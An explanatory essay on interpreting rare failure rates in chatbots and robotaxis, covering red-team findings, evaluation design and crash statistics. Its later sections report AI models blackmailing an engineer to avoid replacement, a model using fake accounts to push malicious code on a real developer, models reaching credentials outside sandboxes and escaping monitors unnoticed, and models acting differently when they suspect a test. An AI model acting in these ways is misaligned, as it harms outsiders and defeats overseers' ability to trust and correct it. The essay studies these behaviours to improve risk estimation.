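Chatbots have far more users than robotaxis have passengers, so the same rate means more cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes conversations that raise safety concerns such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". It estimates the share of weekly users who have them but doesn't give the total number of users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced more than 800 million weekly users at a company event that month, as the marketing site WERSM reported. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI now puts the total above 1.2 billion.

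| What the conversation contains | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The two rows overlap because some people show both kinds of sign. The last column is only an illustration, since the shares are more than a year old and OpenAI warned that they might change materially. The user total may also be too high, because OpenAI has acknowledged that people with several accounts or devices can be double-counted, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. These are weekly figures, though, and different people will have such conversations in different weeks, so the number of people over a year is probably higher.

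OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that only 0.01% of messages do, so the same problem looks seven times rarer when messages are counted instead of users. Counting users is better for estimating how many people may need help, while counting messages is better for estimating how often the model has to respond to such signs.

Rare conversations are also hard to count. Suppose 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's detector finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds 300 people, and the measured share is 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 0.06%, the measured share rises to 0.10%, even though the users haven't changed. OpenAI makes this point itself, comparing the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

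All these figures measure exposure, and ChatGPT may respond well to many of these users. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses in real mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after, so outsiders cannot calculate how many there were. Despite the rarity of these conversations, OpenAI had consulted more than 170 clinicians about them and was adding tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety testing. "Extremely rare" describes the share fairly but is a poor guide to the amount of work involved. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that could not keep up.

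### When the rare situation is a person

Some people are in a rare situation every time they go out. A few wheelchair users, for example, push themselves backwards with their feet. If a robotaxi used the direction people face to predict where they will go, it would predict that a wheelchair user backing into the road was about to move away from it.

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the pedestrians a fleet meets travels this way, and that the software predicts their path wrongly one time in 100. For everyone else it is wrong one time in a million. The average over all pedestrians is

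(1/100,000 × 1/100) + (99,999/100,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1.1 in a million.

Without the wheelchair users, the average would be 1.0 in a million, a difference that hardly anyone would notice in a safety report. But a wheelchair user who crosses in front of four of these cars a day can expect about 15 wrong predictions a year. Not all of them would lead to a collision, but this person's risk at each crossing is 10,000 times that of other pedestrians. Road workers would have been in a similar position with the perception system that Koopman's team tested, because the supposedly unusual clothing, a yellow jacket, is their uniform.

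The same thing can happen with a chatbot. If 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a model could mishandle all of them and still handle 99.99% of messages perfectly. In OpenAI's own tests on more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time, and the updated version did so 92% of the time. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to cause trouble, so a typical user in distress did not face a 73% chance of a bad response. But the August version was already ChatGPT's default model, and its success in answering hundreds of millions of people's everyday questions would have revealed little about this weakness.

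Reporting risk separately for each group helps, but it brings back the reference class problem. A company could divide its users into ever smaller groups until each contained only one person, too few for useful statistics. As with situations, people should be grouped by features that affect what the system has to do, such as how they move or whether they are in distress. These groups may still be small. To show with 95% confidence that the robotaxi is wrong about fewer than one in 1,000 people moving backwards in wheelchairs, a company would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. If one in 100,000 pedestrians moves this way, its fleet would have to pass 300 million pedestrians to collect that many encounters. Ten volunteers on a test track could make 3,000 crossings in a couple of weeks, though they would not represent everyone who moves this way.

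## Red-team findings and inputs that someone chooses

A robotaxi company can estimate how many of its trips will be foggy by multiplying the number of trips by the chance of fog, because fog doesn't come more often to cars that handle it badly. But chatbot users choose what they type. An attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail and reuses them. Other users have needs that lead them into the same unusual kind of conversation every day. In both cases, the input's share of everyone's messages is a poor guide to how often the failure will happen and who it will affect. Good behaviour in tests may also not carry over to ordinary use if the model can tell the two apart.

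### Attackers repeat whatever works

Suppose one message in a billion makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, and users send it a billion messages a week. If nobody is looking for the failure, the company should expect about one a week. Then someone finds such a message and posts it online, and 200 people each send it 50 times a day. The chatbot now receives it 70,000 times a week, although nobody has changed the model. The one-in-a-billion rate was correct only for people who weren't looking for the failure.

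Rarity does make the first success harder to find. If a fraction f of possible inputs cause the failure, and an attacker tries k of them at random, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If f is one in a million, three million tries give a 95% chance that at least one works. Few people would type that many messages, but a program can send them, and attackers who learn from failed attempts will need fewer. Once they find an input that works reliably, they can reuse it with almost no effort until the company notices and blocks it. The damage therefore depends on how quickly the company reacts, how many people want the output, and whether the output gives them anything they couldn't have found in a library.

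Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, as an attacker would. When they succeed, they show that the behaviour is possible for that version of the model with those safeguards, but not how often it will happen. If experts succeed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, it doesn't follow that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong, or even that 5% of attacks will succeed, since attackers can repeat the 50 that worked.

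A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because how reassuring it is depends on how long and how skilfully people searched. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning an input that gets round the model's safeguards with very serious results. Because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks, Anthropic also accepted that its safeguards would block some harmless requests. That makes sense if one successful attacker can do a lot of damage, but it would be hard to justify if the risk depended on the share of ordinary requests that are attacks.

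### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so the weakness depends on how people use ChatGPT. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

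Long conversations are a foreseeable use of ChatGPT, even if short ones are more common and someone could call the long ones edge cases. OpenAI gave no figure for how many conversations are long, but it had already planned for them, since ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during very long sessions. Some users are also more likely to have them than others. Someone who is lonely, or writing a novel with the chatbot's help, may have one every evening.

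An overall average would hide who bears the risk, as with the wheelchair users who move backwards. If 1% of users have only long conversations and everyone else has only short ones, only that 1% encounter the weakness, and they encounter it every time.

The people most at risk may also be the ones who talk longest. Suppose that 1% of all conversations are long and one in 1,000 involves suicidal thoughts. If the two were unrelated, one conversation in 100,000 would be both. But if a fifth of the conversations about suicidal thoughts are long, the figure is 20 in 100,000, and multiplying the two overall rates would underestimate the dangerous combination by a factor of 20. Testers who check one message at a time could miss the problem entirely, since each message in such a conversation may be ordinary.

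According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that after an update in October 2025, the model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. That could mean that fewer than 5% of these conversations contain a failure. But if it means that 95% of replies are acceptable, and failures occur independently, only 36% of conversations with 20 replies would have no failures.

More recently, OpenAI has developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. With a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, it tried summaries that carry safety-related context forward, and reported that safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The company still describes recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

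### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known dispute over contrived tests concerns Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies, where each model could read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone. The companies gave the models only harmless business goals. The researchers then tested how the models behaved when they faced replacement by an updated version or when their goals clashed with the company's new direction. According to highlights reprinted by beSpacific, models from every developer resorted to malicious insider behaviour in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

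One scenario had already appeared in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. (A system card is a document a developer publishes about a model and its tests.) Willison's post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the passage. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

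There are strong reasons not to treat this result as a forecast. The researchers closed off the harmless ways for the model to achieve its goal and put a secret about the relevant person in an inbox it could read, whereas an office assistant can usually object or ask another manager. If each of these conditions is uncommon, the combination may be extremely rare, and the study measured behaviour only when all of them were present. A model trained on a lot of fiction may also respond to a secret that appears beside a threat as if it were the set-up for a plot.

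These objections are good reasons not to treat the blackmail rate as a prediction about real offices, but they don't undermine the finding that the behaviour is possible. That finding refutes any claim that safety training rules out blackmail. One company's training is also unlikely to explain the behaviour, because models from every developer misbehaved.

The affair shouldn't affect what the model does, since blackmail would still be wrong if the engineer had cheated on a tax return instead. The situation is better described as one where the model can achieve its goal only by harming someone. That category is broader, but the study doesn't show how often such situations occur in use or how the models' behaviour varies across them. On the website LessWrong, one commenter on the study suggested that models might be eager to act unethically in scenarios that nobody had yet tried. That is possible,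 but there will always be untested scenarios, so the same reply could be used to defend any suspicion about a model, whatever the tests found.

A later incident involved no planted secret. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. This was still a test, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards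 on Anthropic's general releases. But nobody had written the scenario to provoke an attack on an outsider, so the incident is harder to dismiss as contrived.

### Tests that are hard on purpose

When tests produce alarming results, developers often reply that they built the tests to provoke failure. They are right that the failure rates in such tests don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns in its system cards that some test sets are deliberately difficult and that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. It calls one group of tests "production benchmarks", which a reader who misses the warning could take to mean a sample of everyday messages.

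Using hard test sets is good practice. If a model handles 99.99% of ordinary messages well, a test on 1,000 ordinary messages will usually find no failures, so developers can't use it to tell which version of the model is better. A company that publishes a poor score on a hard test may have a safer product than one that publishes an excellent score on an easy test. Critics who quote a hard-test score as though it were the risk to an average user give companies a reason to stop publishing such scores.

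The same behaviour can have very different rates depending on what people count. In AISI's exercise, it occurred in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, or one per 120 million transcripts. Among only the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, the rate is one in 2.3 million.

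None of these figures is the rate for ordinary customers. AISI had asked for hacking and provided internet access. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, and most of the other transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything real. The best denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had that chance, but that is much harder to count.

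Developers can't infer from a hard test that the failure rate in real use is low, either, because the test doesn't measure that rate. An improvement on the test may also differ in size from the improvement in use. OpenAI's October 2025 update cut undesired responses by 89% on its test set of challenging mental health conversations, but by an estimated 65% in real ones.

Selecting hard cases can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a model fails at random in a fifth of certain conversations, and its developers build a test from the failures. If they run the same model on that test, it will fail only about a fifth of the time, so its failure rate will seem to have fallen by 80% although nobody has changed the model. A fair comparison therefore has to rerun the old version alongside the new one.

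### When the model suspects a test

A test built to provoke failure can overstate how often a model misbehaves in use. It can also understate the rate if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, warns that a system capable of both deception and recognising tests could appear benign to evaluators but behave differently once in use.

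This problem complicates the interpretation of an apparently large improvement at Anthropic. The company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Because the sandbox was weakened, these percentages don't measure how often the models do this in actual use. The difference between the models would normally be more informative, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

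UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports even more suspicion in AISI's own tests before the model's release. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. A model can consider this without believing that it is being evaluated, and doing so needn't change its behavior.

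A little algebra shows how much it could matter. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of runs. Let a be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and b its rate in the others. The test then measures

m = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3% of all runs. These numbers are close to the published figures, but those come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. If suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves in 3% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the failures fall in the remaining 4% of runs, and the rate in those runs is 75%. If it misbehaves only when it suspects a test, that rate is zero. The measured 3% is consistent with all of these possibilities, so a company can't use it alone to claim that the behaviour is rare when the model takes a situation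 to be real.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. AISI's researchers recreated the July incident in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. So a developer can't excuse bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that the situation was fake, since it might write the same about a real one.

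According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of the evaluation. Anthropic has published some evidence from its automated audits, in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox despite its lower awareness score, which is a small sign that awareness isn't the whole explanation.

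Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by making tests more realistic. UK AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and reports that this substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. But more realism may not be enough. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and the newer ones could distinguish tests from real use when the researchers asked them to. Evaluators can also alter a model's internal activity during a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models to do this.

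Records of real use avoid the artificial setting, but they contain only what a company's monitoring catches. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one of AISI's experiments, researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. As 凤凰网科技 reports, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Because AISI had asked for escapes and switched off the model's safeguards, the experiment doesn't measure how often the model would try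 to escape on its own. But it shows that the model can sometimes escape a simulated sandbox undetected, which makes a log with no alarms weaker evidence that nothing happened.

### From a finding to an estimate of risk

To estimate risk from a red-team finding, a company needs several further measurements. Let A be the number of occasions in a week on which the product meets the situation, whether by chance or because someone chose it. Let q be the chance that the product then fails, d the chance that somebody or something stops the failure before it does harm, and h the average harm when nothing does. The expected harm in a week is

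H = A × q × (1 − d) × h.

A red-team finding establishes that q was above zero under the conditions of the test. To fill in the rest, the company would have to find out:

- how often the situation arises in real use, counted by user and by conversation as well as by message;
- for an attack, how many people are likely to try it, how much effort the first success takes and how easily others can copy it;
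- how the failure rate changes when testers vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the engineer's secret;
- whether the product has safeguards that the tested version lacked;
- whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test;
- how many failures the monitoring misses, which testers can estimate by planting known ones;
- how bad the consequences are when a failure gets through.

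Some of these numbers will remain rough. A company can use its own records to estimate how often long conversations occur, but those records can't show how many attackers there will be next year. Attackers will react to what the company does, and a successful attack that is widely shared will attract more of them. Statistical forecasts can use a small sample to estimate how often rarer behaviour will occur, but only if the sample resembles the use the company wants to predict.

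A company can revise a safety claim before it knows how often a failure will occur. After models reached real systems and people during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company said in the Fable 5.1 system card that the incidents had increased its uncertainty. It made the change without estimating how often customers would see such behaviour, and it counted the incidents even though they had happened in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed for the evaluation group METR, also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

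## How rare failures add up

A company that calls a failure rare often lets people assume that the failure adds little to the total harm. Each failure may add little even when all of them together do a great deal of harm. If a car's dangerous mistakes come equally from 100,000 weaknesses, each weakness causes 0.001% of them, and the company can truthfully play down each one as it comes to light.

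*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars. Each averages one unsafe "surprise" per million miles, where a surprise is a situation that the developers didn't foresee and that the car handles dangerously. One car has 100 kinds of surprise and meets each kind once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds and meets each once per 100 billion miles. Because their total rates are the same, the cars start out equally dangerous.

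The developers then drive each car a billion miles and fix whatever goes wrong. Each car logs about 1,000 surprises. The car with 100 kinds of surprise has encountered each kind about ten times, so with luck its developers can fix them all. The car with 100,000 kinds has encountered only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million. Halving its rate of surprises this way would take about 69 billion miles of driving. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing.

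### Telling the two cars apart

Developers don't know in advance how many kinds of surprise their car has, but they can learn something from how many kinds appear in the log exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

share of future events that will be of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N,

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the total number of events.

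This works because any of the N events could have come last if the log were shuffled. The last event was new when it happened only if no other event in the log is of the same kind. The share of one-off events in the log is therefore a good guess at the chance that the next event will be new.

In the log of the 100,000-kind car, about 990 of the 1,000 events are one-offs, and the other ten or so form pairs. The estimate is 990/1,000, so about 99% of future surprises will be new. The log of the 100-kind car will probably have no one-offs, so the estimate is close to zero.

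The developers can tell these two cars apart well before a billion miles:

| Miles driven | Surprises logged | Estimated share of new kinds, 100-kind car | Estimated share of new kinds, 100,000-kind car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | about 10 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 100 million | about 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | about 1,000 | almost 0% | 99% |

After 10 million miles, both logs consist mostly of kinds of failure that have happened only once, as almost any short log would. So a critic who sees ten unrelated failures in a new robotaxi service can't conclude that thousands more kinds will follow.

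Developers can also use the estimate to predict how much repairs will help. If they fix every kind of failure in the log and change nothing else, the rate of surprises should fall to about n₁/N of what it was. Suppose 600 of 1,000 events belong to recurring kinds and 400 are one-offs. Fixing every logged kind would leave about 40% of the original rate, or one surprise per 2.5 million miles. That would be a real improvement, but the developers would still have many failures to find.

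All this depends on how people sort events into kinds, which is the reference class problem again. Every event will be a one-off if they sort too finely, and none will be if they sort too coarsely. Two events should count as the same kind here if one repair would prevent both.

Sorting failures by repair also reveals an assumption in Koopman's example, that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Uber's software repair after the Tempe crash presumably helped in many situations that nobody had listed. If 100,000 situations trigger only 50 weaknesses, the car is far easier to fix than if each situation needed its own repair. Engineers can check this by taking a repair designed for one failure, replaying other old failures, and counting how many it would have prevented.

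Whether real cars have a heavy tail is therefore an empirical question, and Koopman leaves it open, putting a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that follows the two cars. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, also point out that people discuss the "long-tail challenge" without clearly defining it. A company could provide evidence by publishing the Good–Turing share as its mileage grows. A share that falls towards zero would suggest a manageable list of problems, while one that stays high would suggest a heavy tail. The company would have to restart the count after moving to a new city or substantially changing the software, because the estimate assumes that future driving resembles the driving in the log.

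### Weighing failures by harm

Koopman's example counts all surprises equally, but a scraped bumper and a death are very different outcomes. The expected harm over a given distance is

H = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + f₃h₃ + …,

where f is how often each kind of failure occurs over that distance and h is the average harm it does.

Suppose a fleet has a scrape every 100,000 miles, causing 1 unit of harm each time, and a grave crash every 100 million miles, causing 5,000 units. Over 100 million miles, the scrapes cause 1,000 units of harm in total and the single crash causes 5,000. The crash is about 0.1% of the failures but 83% of the harm. A very rare failure can therefore contribute a large share of the harm, and anyone who claims that a rare failure contributes little needs a figure for its harm as well as its frequency.

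For the same reason, a low Good–Turing estimate may not show that a system is safe. Even if only 1% of future failures are of new kinds, those failures could cause most of the harm, and the log contains no information about how severe they will be. Many rare failures are harmless, though, so a long list of odd situations doesn't by itself mean much expected harm. For example, a robotaxi that can't identify a person carrying a disco ball may simply stop and wait.

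### When the whole fleet fails at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The outage knocked out traffic lights across a third of the city. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Some of the cars blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening.

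Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when the service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

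As an invented example, suppose the staff can answer four requests a minute. If one request comes in each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If six come in, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. Each request is no harder to answer than before, so a test of one car at one dark signal could have gone perfectly without revealing the problem.

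In a correlated failure, many copies of a system fail together because they share a cause. Imagine a city with 1,000 cars that each stall for one hour in every 10,000. If they stall independently, the city will usually have no stalled cars and occasionally one or two. If they all stall together, it will have none for more than a year and then 1,000 in the same hour. The average number of stalled cars is the same in both cases, but 1,000 at once could stop ambulances across the city. Anyone adding up expected harm should therefore count the joint failure separately, with its own frequency and a much larger harm.

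Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, which is reasonable, since human drivers had to cope with them too. But unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars all wait for answers from the same company and run the same software, and a defect in a robotaxi's software is usually present in the whole fleet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that in April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Apollo Go appeared to shut down across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed.

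### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Developers want to train a car on the situations where it is dangerous, but those situations are scarce. Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity. A neural network learns by computing an adjustment to its parameters from each example in a batch and applying the average. Most driving is uneventful, and the adjustments from uneventful examples cancel out over time, but each one adds a little noise. Only a small share ρ of examples, such as crashes and near misses, consistently moves the network towards safer driving.

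Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate of the right adjustment, which uses every example, with a filtered one that counts the uneventful examples as zero. Both are correct on average. But if the uneventful examples are individually as noisy as the critical ones, then

variance of the usual estimate ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of the filtered estimate.

If one example in a million is critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance, so developers need about a million times as many examples to make it equally precise. This result depends on a strong assumption about noise, which Liu and Feng think is most plausible early in training.

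One remedy is to train only on the critical examples, but someone has to pick them out. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. A recording of a crash may also include a long stretch of ordinary driving before anything dangerous happens.

The scarcity of data also makes it hard to establish the premise that rare failures contribute little to total harm. A company can soon measure the harm from a failure that happens every week, but it has to rely on simulation or judgement for one that has happened once or never. Still, the curse of rarity makes progress difficult, not impossible. In 2022 Liu and Feng wrote that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers, but Waymo's crash record no longer supports that as a general statement.

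### Forecasting a chatbot's rare failures from a small test

Chatbot developers may test a model on a few thousand messages before users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict from a small test how likely a model is to do something after release that it never did in the test.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" measures, for each query, the probability p that a reply shows the behaviour in question. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 would pass an ordinary test, but its p is one in 10,000. The paper defines Q(n) as the value of p that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly the highest p to expect among n queries.

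To extend Q(n) beyond the size of the test, they convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Writing ψ(n) for the score that one query in n reaches, this means

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b, and so ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

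The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends it to a larger n, and converts the result back to a probability with Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under this method it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast p for the most dangerous query is therefore about one in 460 among 10,000 queries and about one in 60 among 100,000. The model might never misbehave in a test of 1,000 queries, but the developers would still have good reason to expect misbehavior when it handles many more.

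In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. On average the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. But the probabilities being forecast were mostly tiny, and the average error was less than two percentage points.

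The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

A second test concerned misaligned actions. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average. When the test sample contained no misaligned choices, which is when developers most need a forecast, the error was 14 points. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

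They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds when each gets one reply. As with an attacker who tries many inputs, this chance can be high even if each query's own probability p is low. Each query adds almost nothing, like each of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's car example. Forecasts of this combined chance from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

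A company could use this method to look for problems before release, but it shouldn't treat a low forecast as proof of safety. The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand queries to a billion would take six. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but attackers change their queries in response to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it. Because the line is based on only ten scores, a slightly different sample can shift it substantially.

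### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence that rare failures add little harm comes from counting injuries rather than listing kinds of failure. Waymo publishes a comparison covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo reports.

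| Crashes involving | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians and 86% lower for cyclists. These totals include crashes in situations nobody had thought to test. If Waymo's fleet were like Koopman's car, with its 100,000 kinds of surprise, it would have met about 271 surprises over this distance. Nearly all of them would have been new, and most of those that injured someone should be in the table. So even if Waymo's cars have many rare weaknesses, those weaknesses haven't caused enough injuries to cancel the cars' advantage elsewhere. This supports the premise much more strongly than arguing that one particular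 failure was unusual.

The human figures come from police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 and the reduction 74%, which is still large, but the number avoided would fall from 841 to about 513. Waymo announced in September 2026 that the data was "unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, presenting an estimate as a count.

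The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent group, reached a similar conclusion from older data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. IIHS still had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

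Some critics say the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo partly answers this with an insurance study of 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for recent car models driven by people. Some of those people were presumably drunk or distracted, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also doesn't adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night, and the cities in the comparison get hardly any snow.

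Another criticism came in July 2026, when a report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, says the figure rested on three Waymo crashes. According to an editor's note on that article, the researchers have since retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, says one of the three crashes happened when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, where an empty Waymo was waiting.

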